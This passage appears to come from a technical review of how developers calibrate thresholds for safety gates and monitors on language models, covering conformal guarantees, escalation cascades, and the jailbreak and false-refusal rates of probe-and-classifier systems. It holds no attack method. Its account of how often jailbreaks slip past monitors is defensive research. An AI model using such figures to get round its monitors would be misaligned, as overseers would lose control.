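The same procedure can cap the missed-intervention rate at $\beta$ using harmful examples. The developer scores $m$ harmful requests, sets the threshold at the $j$-th smallest score, where $j = \lfloor \beta(m+1) \rfloor$ (rounding down), and opens the gate on every score at or above it. A new harmful request scores below the threshold with probability at most $j/(m+1)$, which is no more than $\beta$. With 199 harmful examples and a 10% cap, the threshold is the 20th smallest score. Vovk calls a guarantee for each class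 separately "label conditional".

One threshold can't always satisfy both a cap on false interventions and a cap on misses. Suppose harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful requests have scores that follow the same curve centred on 2. The AUROC is 0.92. A 1% cap on false interventions requires a threshold of about 2.33, which misses 63% of harmful requests. A 10% cap on misses requires a threshold of about 0.72, which triggers the intervention on 24% of harmless requests. Meeting both caps would require the harmful scores to average at least 3.6, for an AUROC of about 0.995.

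More calibration data would not help here, because the scores for the two kinds of request overlap too much. The developer has to find a better score, relax one of the caps, or escalate the requests that fall between the two thresholds.

### Limiting damage rather than counting errors

The recipe counts every false intervention the same, however much damage it does. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any bounded loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on calibration request $i$ when the threshold is $t$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The method picks the lowest threshold $\hat{t}$ that satisfies

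$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next request is then at most $\alpha$.

The proof compares $\hat{t}$ with $t^*$, the threshold the developer would choose if the new request's loss were already known. This is the lowest threshold at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. Because $t^*$ doesn't depend on the order of the requests, exchangeability implies that the new request's expected loss at $t^*$ is at most $\alpha$. The actual method uses $B$ in place of the unknown loss. Since $B$ is at least as large as that loss, $\hat{t}$ is at least as high as $t^*$. A higher threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at $\hat{t}$ is also at most $\alpha$.

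If the loss is 1 for a false opening and 0 otherwise, this becomes the original recipe. In the example, nine openings plus one is ten, which is 5% of 200.

For a gate, the loss could be 0 when the gate stays closed, 0.2 when the intervention makes the answer slightly worse, and 1 when it causes a needless refusal. To keep the average loss below 0.02 with 199 calibration requests, the developer needs a threshold at which the losses total at most $0.02 \times 200 - 1 = 3$. That allows three needless refusals or 15 slightly worse answers.

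The method can't cap the combined loss from false and missed interventions, because raising the threshold reduces one and increases the other. The combined loss is therefore not monotone, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. They address this by replacing each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. But a high enough threshold misses every harmful request, so the replacement would count every harmful request as missed at every threshold.

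Two later papers look for ways around the requirement that losses be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares correcting each loss separately with correcting only the average loss. Correcting the average is less pessimistic but lacks the adjustment for a finite sample. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs stability rather than monotonicity. Stability means roughly that leaving out one example should not much change how well the chosen setting performs. Monotone losses always meet this condition.

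### An average over calibration sets

The 5% in the guarantee is an average over both possible calibration sets and new requests. The developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold calculated from it has a fixed false-intervention rate that may be above or below 5%.

If the scores are independent and have no ties, this rate follows a Beta$(n+1-k,\,k)$ distribution. In the running example, this is Beta$(10, 190)$, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and one in 20 gives a rate above about 7.8%. A developer who drew a set from that worst 5% would cause more than 77,000 false interventions instead of the expected 49,950.

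Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread in their experiments. They used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, though part of that spread came from the limited number of test images.

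Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for their 10% error rate, where the realised rate is usually between 8% and 12%, but much less reassuring for a gate with a cap of 0.1%. With 999 examples and that cap, the standard deviation of the realised rate is about as large as the cap, and one calibration set in 20 gives a rate of about 0.3% or more.

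### A guarantee for the threshold in use

A developer who wants more assurance can choose a higher threshold, so that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proposes an "umbrella algorithm" for this, which works with any scoring method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give its formula. The developer uses the smallest $k$ for which

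$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

Exactly 5% of all harmless requests score above a certain level. The $k$-th smallest calibration score is below that level, and so too low, only if at least $k$ of the calibration scores are below it. The sum is the probability that this happens.

With $n = 199$ and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives $k = 195$. The chance of exceeding the cap is then 2.7%, compared with 6.4% for $k = 194$. The average false-intervention rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the gate will also catch fewer harmful requests. Vovk derives an equivalent condition for conformal prediction.

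A developer who already has a threshold and only wants to check it can use an older method. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) shows how to put limits on a proportion after counting cases in a random sample. For a gate, the upper limit is the highest false-intervention rate at which that few false openings or fewer would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. Four false openings on 1,000 fresh harmless requests give a limit of 0.91% at 95% confidence, so the threshold passes a 1% cap, but it would fail with five, which give a limit of about 1.05%.

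Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, point out that conformal prediction requires the developer to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the data, and they calculate how much correcting for choosing it afterwards loosens the guarantee. It is therefore a mistake to count the errors first and then report the result as a conformal guarantee. By their formulas, four errors in 199 examples give an upper limit on the error rate of about 4.5% with a direct binomial bound and 8.1% with the corrected conformal one, so the direct bound is better for a threshold that already exists.

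### Trying several thresholds

Testing many thresholds on the same data and keeping the most convenient one creates a further problem, because each unsafe threshold could pass by luck. For each threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above $\alpha$. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. For false openings, the p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number or fewer if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$.

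The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of settings. Fixed-sequence testing usually loses less statistical power. The developer orders the settings without looking at the calibration data, starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests each at the full level $\delta$. The developer stops at the first failure and keeps a setting that passed.

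Suppose that a developer wants 95% confidence in a 1% cap and has 1,000 independent harmless requests:

| Threshold | False openings | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.00004 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.003 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.029 | Pass |
| 0.85 | 7 | 0.22 | Fail, so stop |

The developer can use 0.90. The Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would require a p-value of at most 0.0125 and allow only 0.95.

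*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which applies the method to saving memory in language models, explains why no correction is necessary. The procedure cannot approve any unsafe setting without approving the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This argument covers only one sequence, so a developer who runs several and picks the best result needs a further correction or fresh data.

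Learn then Test doesn't require a monotone loss and can tune several parameters at once, so a developer could use it to choose a threshold and a steering strength together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the settings that pass meet the error limit, so the developer can use the same data to pick the one that catches the most harmful requests.

The method can also control several risks at once. *When to Forget* (2026) uses it to choose when a language-model agent should edit its context, with a 20% cap on each of two risks. Each test allows a 2.5% chance of error, for 95% confidence overall. If no policy passes, the agent leaves its context alone. A gate could work the same way, with one cap on false interventions and another on misses. If no threshold passed both tests, the intervention would stay off.

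### How much data this takes

Each guarantee has a minimum number of harmless calibration examples:

| Cap on false interventions | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The average guarantee needs $n \ge (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ calibration examples (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025, *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*). With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the gate must never open. For confidence $1-\delta$, the minimum is $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and the gate must handle that many harmless requests without a false opening.

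It's better to have many more calibration examples than the minimum of 299. With 299, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one strange but harmless prompt can set it, and the average false-intervention rate is 0.33%, far below the 1% cap. With 10,000 examples, the threshold can be low enough that 83 of them score above it, for an average rate of 0.84%. The gate can then open more often and catch more harmful requests under the same guarantee.

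These numbers depend on the examples being independent. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem, in a calibration set of 492 problems with an average of 4.74 answers each. By a standard approximation, these roughly 2,330 answers provide only about as much information as 870 independent ones. A gate's calibration set has the same weakness if it includes many turns from one conversation or many rewordings of one prompt. Keeping only one example from each conversation or set of rewordings is a safe remedy.

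That paper also shows how hard certification can be. With one answer per problem, the Bonferroni correction certified no policy in any of 300 trials at the main target. The two best fixed sequences certified a policy in 23 and 22 of those trials.

### Ranking matters more than calibrated probabilities

Unlike the break-even rule, which needs scores that are accurate probabilities, the methods in this section use only the order of the scores. If a developer replaced every score with its square root, the threshold would change, but the gate would open on exactly the same requests.

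In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) tested how much calibrated probabilities help in practice. Their gate decides, for each input, whether a simple model can replace one that needs more compute. An input counts as safe if the simple model's error exceeds the other model's by at most a set amount. They chose the gate's threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of unsafe inputs among those sent to the simple model, and ran the method on 35 datasets.

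At one tolerance, with a 20% cap, recalibrating the gate's probabilities cut their average error from 0.184 to 0.060, but the share of inputs sent to the simple model fell slightly, from 44.6% to 42.1%. The drop presumably came from datasets where the fitted correction created ties or reversed the order. A perfect gate could have sent 74% of inputs to the simple model. The gate's median AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the shortfall came from poor ranking.

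The guarantee did less well at strict caps. Uddin and colleagues wanted the rate to exceed the cap at most 10% of the time. Among the combinations of dataset and tolerance where the method found a usable threshold, the measured rate exceeded a 20% cap in 8 of 66 cases (12%) and a 10% cap in 7 of 34 (21%). Small test samples explain some of this. Another reason is that the 10% limit applies to all 210 combinations, including those where the method approved no threshold and so could not fail. The chance of failure can therefore be higher for a developer whose threshold has been approved.

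Their search procedure is another possible cause. They justify it by fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm starts with the loosest threshold, continues past failures and accepts the first threshold that passes. Testing many thresholds this way makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. A valid search would start with a strict threshold and stop at the first failure. It couldn't start with the strictest, because too few inputs would score above it to run the test. For a 10% cap at 90% confidence, at least 22 calibration inputs must score above the threshold, even if all of them are safe.

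### What the guarantee leaves out

A cap on the overall error rate allows much higher rates in some groups. Vovk's example is a method with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. If 3% of harmless requests are mathematics questions, a gate with a 5% cap could open on every one of them, as long as it opened on no more than about 2% of the rest. CAST's failure on mathematics could therefore have happened even with a valid guarantee.

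Developers can set a separate threshold for each group they can identify, but each group then needs its own calibration set. Ten groups with a 0.1% cap at 95% confidence would need about 30,000 harmless examples in total. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual input would make the prediction sets almost uninformative. Vovk proves that if a method achieved 95% coverage for every input under every distribution, then for almost any input that is unlikely to recur exactly, its prediction set would include each possible label at least 95% of the time.

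The cap also doesn't limit the share of openings that are wrong. Uddin and colleagues do bound a share of this kind, and their feasibility condition shows what it would take for a safety gate. If $\pi$ is the base rate and at most a share $a$ of openings may be wrong, then

$$\frac{\text{share of harmful requests caught}}{\text{false-intervention rate}} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-a)}{\pi a}.$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and $a = 10\%$, the gate's catch rate must be at least 8,991 times its false-intervention rate. A gate that catches 90% of harmful requests would therefore need a false-intervention rate of about 0.01%. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes roughly 30,000 harmless examples with no false interventions.

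Finally, the guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct. Suppose that five of the 199 "harmless" calibration requests are really harmful and have the highest scores. The threshold is then too high, and the average false-intervention rate is about 2.6% instead of 5%. The cap still holds, but the gate misses more harmful requests than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by using an estimate of how many labels are wrong to choose a lower score as the threshold.

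Labelling errors in the other direction can push the false-intervention rate above the cap. If annotators mistake the most alarming 2% of harmless requests for harmful ones, those requests never enter the calibration set. In use, the gate will probably open on nearly all of them, and the actual rate will average about 6.9%.

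## Sending uncertain cases to a second check

When a cap on false interventions and a cap on misses require different thresholds, a developer can use both thresholds and send requests that score between them to a second check. The labels in a request's conformal prediction set then determine what the gate does.

### A gate with three outcomes

The developer computes one threshold, $t_b$, from harmless (benign) calibration requests and another, $t_h$, from harmful ones, using the recipes for the two caps. The set includes the label "harmless" if the probe's score is at or below $t_b$, and "harmful" if the score is at or above $t_h$.

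Here are nine invented scores of each kind:

- Harmless: 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.37, 0.52, 0.71
- Harmful: 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.66, 0.75, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97

With both caps at 20%, $t_b$ is the eighth smallest harmless score, 0.52, and $t_h$ is the second smallest harmful score, 0.44.

| Score of a new request | Labels in the set | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.44 | Harmless | Stays closed |
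| 0.44 to 0.52 | Both | Escalates |
| Above 0.52 | Harmful | Opens |

A new harmless request has at most a 20% chance of scoring above 0.52, and a new harmful one has at most a 20% chance of scoring below 0.44. The chance of an unreviewed mistake is therefore at most 20% for each kind of request. The outcome for escalated requests depends on the second check.

If $t_h$ were higher than $t_b$, scores between them would get neither label. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) explains that these empty sets can arise when the classes are well separated for the chosen error levels, so the developer may be able to set stricter levels. With a single score, the simplest remedy is to lower $t_h$ to $t_b$, which reduces misses and leaves one threshold that meets both caps.

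*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a prediction set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. A single probe score can't support that interpretation, because an unfamiliar request could get any score. The interpretation makes more sense if each label has its own score, such as the distance to the nearest known example with that label. A request far from both groups then gets an empty set, and the gate escalates it.

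The two calibrations have to be separate because harmful requests are rare. In the running example, a method that labelled every request harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. It would meet a 95% guarantee over all requests but miss all 1,000 harmful ones.

### How overlap determines the escalated share

The caps and the overlap between the two groups of scores determine how many requests the gate escalates. Suppose again that both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the caps are 1% for false interventions and 10% for misses. The table applies this to the million requests:

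| Distance between the average scores | AUROC | Requests escalated | Harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 227,000 | 528 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 33,000 | 150 |
| 3.16 | 0.987 | 20,000 | 102 |
| 3.6 | 0.995 | 200 | 1 |

When AUROC is already high, small gains matter a great deal. Raising it from 0.983 to 0.987 removes almost 40% of the escalations.

A better method of building the sets would not help much here. Sadinle and colleagues prove that if the class probabilities are known, a separate threshold on each label's probability gives the smallest average set for the chosen error levels. Better methods could help more when a gate distinguishes several categories of harm. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) balances a small average set size against a high share of single-label sets, and more single-label sets would mean fewer escalations.

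### Errors among the undisputed cases

The guarantee limits how often sets leave out the true label overall, but sets with only one label can be wrong much more often.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the relation for a method with one overall error rate $\varepsilon$. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so if $\sigma$ is the error rate among single-label sets,

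$$\varepsilon = P(\text{empty}) + \sigma \, P(\text{single}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

If the error rate is 5%, no sets are empty and half of the sets contain both labels, then 10% of the single-label sets are wrong, because all of the errors fall in these sets, whose cases are treated as settled.

The low base rate of harmful requests makes this far worse for a safety gate. When the average scores are 2 apart, the gate opens without review on 372 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so 96% of these openings are wrong even though both caps hold.

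*Selective Conformal Risk Control* first chooses which inputs to decide on, then calibrates the error limit on those inputs alone. However, if the developer chooses the selection threshold from the calibration data, the selected calibration examples are no longer exchangeable with a new input that passes the same threshold. One version of the method restores exchangeability by including the new input when it computes the threshold, so it must repeat the computation for every request.

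A version that needs less computation calculates both thresholds once and adds a safety margin. Suppose 700 of 1,000 calibration examples pass the selection. At 95% confidence, the true share could be as low as 65.7%, so a 10% error limit allows 65 errors among the 700 instead of 70. On CIFAR-10, with a target of deciding 70% of images at 10% error, this version averaged 9.6% error over 100 runs.

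However, the sets for CIFAR-10 contained about 2.5 of the ten possible labels on average. The method controls the error of the set it returns for a selected input, but that set may still contain several labels. A gate needs exactly one label before it can act, so its developer has to make a single-label set one of the selection criteria.

Even a valid limit may be impractical when harm is rare. If the limit allowed at most 10% of unreviewed openings to be wrong, the gate with average scores 2 apart would need such a high threshold that it would open directly on fewer than one of the 1,000 harmful requests. It makes more sense for that gate to take no action on requests below $t_h$ and escalate all the others, so that it never intervenes on the probe's score alone.

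### A probe first and a model second

In Anthropic's system for Claude, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes, and exchanges with high scores go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

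Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs. Computing cost is relative to the oldest, and "serious jailbreaks" are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
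| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in compute comes from the first stage. In the two-classifier design, the small classifier processed everything and used about 77% of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

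The evidence for better security is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the previous design's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The refusal rate, which includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones, also rose slightly.

The probe detected attacks well even without the second stage. The best probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts when each detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. That was almost as good as the Haiku-based classifier, though the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

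For Google's two-threshold cascade, Kramár and colleagues report these error rates for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
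| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. When the probe passed Flash the 8% of prompts whose scores fell in the uncertain middle range, the weighted error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that outperformed Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

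To find the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then return prompts to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error because the probe gets some prompts right that the language model gets wrong. So past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model makes the cascade less accurate and uses more compute. But the error bars overlap at most settings, so the evidence that the cascade saves compute is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

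Designers also need to choose carefully which cases count as uncertain. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Their cascade sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averages the two scores. The cascade outperformed both the probe and the language model alone across a range of amounts of compute, even when the language model was worse than the probe.

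Half of the examples in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. In the running example, however, the median request is harmless, so a gate that escalated the middle 2% of scores would send 20,000 ordinary requests to the second check and almost none of the harmful ones. Calibrating thresholds on each label avoids this mistake.

A developer can also get a conformal guarantee for the whole cascade by treating it as one gate. The developer runs each harmless calibration request through the cascade and records a final score, giving the lowest possible score to any request that the probe doesn't flag. The usual conformal procedure then caps the cascade's false-intervention rate.

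### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

A system can also respond to uncertainty in ways other than seeking a second opinion. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use conformal sets to decide whether a robot should act, ask its user a question, or request a demonstration to learn from.

The robot's control program proposes ten possible sequences of movements. Another model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) describes the results in words. It then assigns a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above", according to how well it fits the user's instruction. The conformal set contains every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold:

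- If the set contains one result, the robot carries out the movements that lead to it.
- If the set contains several options, the robot asks the user which one they meant.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls and corrects the robot, and the corrections become training data.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85% coverage. The model's raw probabilities were overconfident, which led to large sets and too many questions. They got smaller sets by having the model list what the user might have meant and judge the options separately for each meaning.

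One task was to put a cup into one of two bins. On 20 ambiguous instructions, the robot's original program succeeded 35% of the time. Choosing among its proposals without calibration raised this to 50%, but the robot did the wrong thing in 40% of trials. When it used conformal sets and asked questions, it succeeded in 65% and did the wrong thing in 10%. After it was trained on the corrections, it succeeded in 80% but did the wrong thing in 20%, perhaps because it no longer stopped for help. These differences are uncertain because, with only 20 trials, one trial changes a result by 5 percentage points.

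The method also needed less human help. People corrected the robot during about 6% of its steps on the cup task, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the control program triggered the request. The three methods ranked the same way on the other two tasks, which were inserting a block into a hole and, in simulation, placing a nut on a peg. These figures count each question as one step, which seems fair for a quick question but would understate the burden of a difficult one.

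The "none of the above" option would be useful for language models. A system could write one answer with steering and one without, then ask a verifier which, if either, is acceptable. If neither is, a better threshold won't help, and the case belongs in the training data for a new steering vector. Asking the user would be less useful. Someone who wants a cup in the left bin has no reason to lie about it, but someone seeking help with an attack will falsely confirm that the request is for a chemistry class. Asking is therefore better suited to interventions that correct honest mistakes than to those that prevent misuse.

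Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on the predicted results and their descriptions being correct. A system can read a language model's steered answer before showing it to anyone, so it can avoid this problem by writing the steered and unsteered answers in full, though this takes more computation and time.

### Review capacity

Escalating 2% of a million requests produces 20,000 cases. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a person about 1,700 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour days. In the example above with an AUROC of 0.987, about one case in 200 would be harmful, so reviewers would spend nearly all of that time on harmless cases.

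*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education and uses language models to check their output. Once real failures had become rare, a false-positive rate of only 1% produced enough false alarms to hide them and overwhelm the analysts. The company made its 21 automated evaluators raise alarms less often and kept a set of severe failures to test whether the evaluators still caught the worst cases.

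Escalating fewer cases requires either relaxing one of the caps or adding a third stage. To get from 20,000 cases to 1,000 by leaving more requests alone, the gate in the example would have to miss 19% of harmful requests instead of 10%. With a third stage, a language model could read all 20,000 cases and pass on the 1,000 that are hardest for it to settle, but people would then see only the cases that two automated checks had passed on.

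### Errors that both stages share

The benefit of a second check depends on its accuracy on escalated cases, which are harder than average. Suppose a probe escalates 5% of harmless requests and the second check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests overall. If their errors are independent, the cascade intervenes on 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 in the running example. If the probe escalates every harmless request that the check would wrongly flag, the figure is 1%, or 9,990. A developer should therefore measure the check's error rates on escalated cases and use them to decide when escalation is worthwhile.

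Improving the second check can't recover a harmful request that the probe misses, because that request never reaches the check. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that a cascade can't fix errors its stages share, and that it is valuable because it keeps the stronger stage's accuracy at a lower cost.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. *JEV-as-a-Judge* points out that showing the second judge the first one's verdict gives it more information but makes its errors depend on the first judge's. A human reviewer who sees a high probe score before reading the request may have the same problem.

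### While a case waits

An automated check can run while the model is still writing. In Anthropic's system, a flag blocks the rest of the response, but the user may already have read the beginning. Holding text back until the check finishes prevents this, but it makes every user whose case is escalated wait.

Human review can take hours, so the system needs a provisional decision. It can withhold the answer, answer without the intervention, or answer with the intervention switched on. It can choose between the last two using the break-even rule for a single threshold. Under the losses assumed earlier, intervening is worthwhile only if a score is more than 12.5 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. In the example with 20,000 escalations, this ratio is only about 10.5 for even the most suspicious escalated score, so the intervention should stay off for all of these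 requests while they wait.

For most users, that provisional decision is final, because they will have left with their answer before a reviewer opens the case. The review can still lead to action against an account or supply a label for the next calibration, but the 102 harmful requests in the queue will already have been answered without the intervention. A developer who can't accept that has to withhold the answers to all the queued requests until review, including nearly 20,000 harmless ones.

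## Checking that the intervention improves the outcome

Even if a gate triggers the intervention on exactly the right inputs, the intervention may not improve the model's answers, so a developer also has to compare the answers with and without it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, made this comparison for medical triage. They used 400 patient cases, and doctors judged that 144 of them described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the hazards in its replies, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from other cases with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues then steered the model along the difference between its average activations on the hazards it had recognised and on those it had missed:

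| Steering | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Recognised hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard strength | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, standard strength | 7 | 7 |
| Ten times the standard strength | 19 | 4 |

The best setting still left 60 hazards unrecognised. In a second model, which passes its computation through named medical concepts, changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had recognised. Changing random concepts did about as well. The gap between the probe and the replies is smaller than it looks, because Basu and colleagues scored the replies by searching for keywords. A better search raised Qwen's unsteered recognition rate from 45% to 73%, so some of the apparent corrections may only be changes in wording.

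Steering can also make the outcome worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that activations in Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model invent more answers.

An intervention can bring a probe's score back to normal without improving the outcome. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly but predicted no better than chance whether the final answer would be wrong. Making the model redo the step before the alarm reduced the share of these problems that set off the probe from nearly all to about a third, but did not produce more correct answers.

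Intervening helps on other tasks. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models prompts that matched entities with obligations and asked which belonged to which. Steering towards the answer that a probe read from the activations raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. A developer can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether intervening will help on their task.

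### The smallest shift that lowers the predicted error

MERA, the method by Hedström and colleagues, can abstain on one input or on a whole task. It uses a probe to decide how far to push the activation, and labelled examples to decide whether pushing helps. The model's error on a question is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label, counting only the valid labels. For each layer, a linear probe with weights $w$ predicts this error from the activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$.

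The developer sets a target $\alpha$, which here is a level of predicted error and not a cap on false interventions. MERA looks for the shortest shift $v$ that meets the target:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (h + v) \le \alpha$$

If $w \cdot h$ is already at or below $\alpha$, the shortest shift is zero and the intervention abstains. Otherwise, only the part of $v$ that lies along $w$ changes the prediction, so any other part would add length for nothing. Setting $v = \lambda w$ and solving $w \cdot h + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = \alpha$ gives

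$$v^{*} = \left( \frac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \right) w.$$

Suppose $w = (0.3, 0.1)$, $h = (2, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The predicted error is 0.8 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 0.1, so the multiplier is $-4$ and the shift is $(-1.2, -0.4)$. The new activation, $(0.8, 1.6)$, has a predicted error of 0.4.

Hedström and colleagues also write the multiplier as $\max(0, (\alpha - w \cdot h)/\lVert w \rVert^2)$, which appears to be a sign error. The fraction is negative whenever the predicted error is too high, so this version would leave those inputs unchanged and raise the predicted error of all the others. Replacing max with min gives the intended rule.

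MERA applies the rule at every layer and token, although each probe is trained at only one position, the first token that gives a valid answer. Hedström and colleagues checked four combinations of model and dataset and found the probes about as accurate at other positions. But the formula controls only the predicted error, and Goel and colleagues' experiment shows that a probe's score can improve without the answers improving.

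### Choosing the target by its results

To find out whether the shifts help, MERA runs the model on $N$ labelled calibration examples, once without steering and once with each of $K$ candidate values of $\alpha$. A candidate passes if it raises accuracy by more than

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. (The developer can also require a minimum improvement on top of this.) MERA uses the passing candidate with the largest gain. If none passes, steering stays off for the whole task.

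With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the margin is $\sqrt{7.6/2000}$, or about 6.2 percentage points. A candidate that raised accuracy from 70% to 75% would fail, and MERA would abstain.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its true mean. The limit is proportional to the width of the range that the values can take. The proof in Hedström and colleagues' appendix assumes a performance score between 0 and 1. Accuracy fits that assumption, but a change in accuracy does not, because each question contributes 1 if steering corrects the answer, −1 if it spoils the answer and 0 otherwise. The range is twice as wide, so the margin should be twice as large, and the appendix doesn't allow for this:

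| Calibration examples | Published margin | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 12.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |

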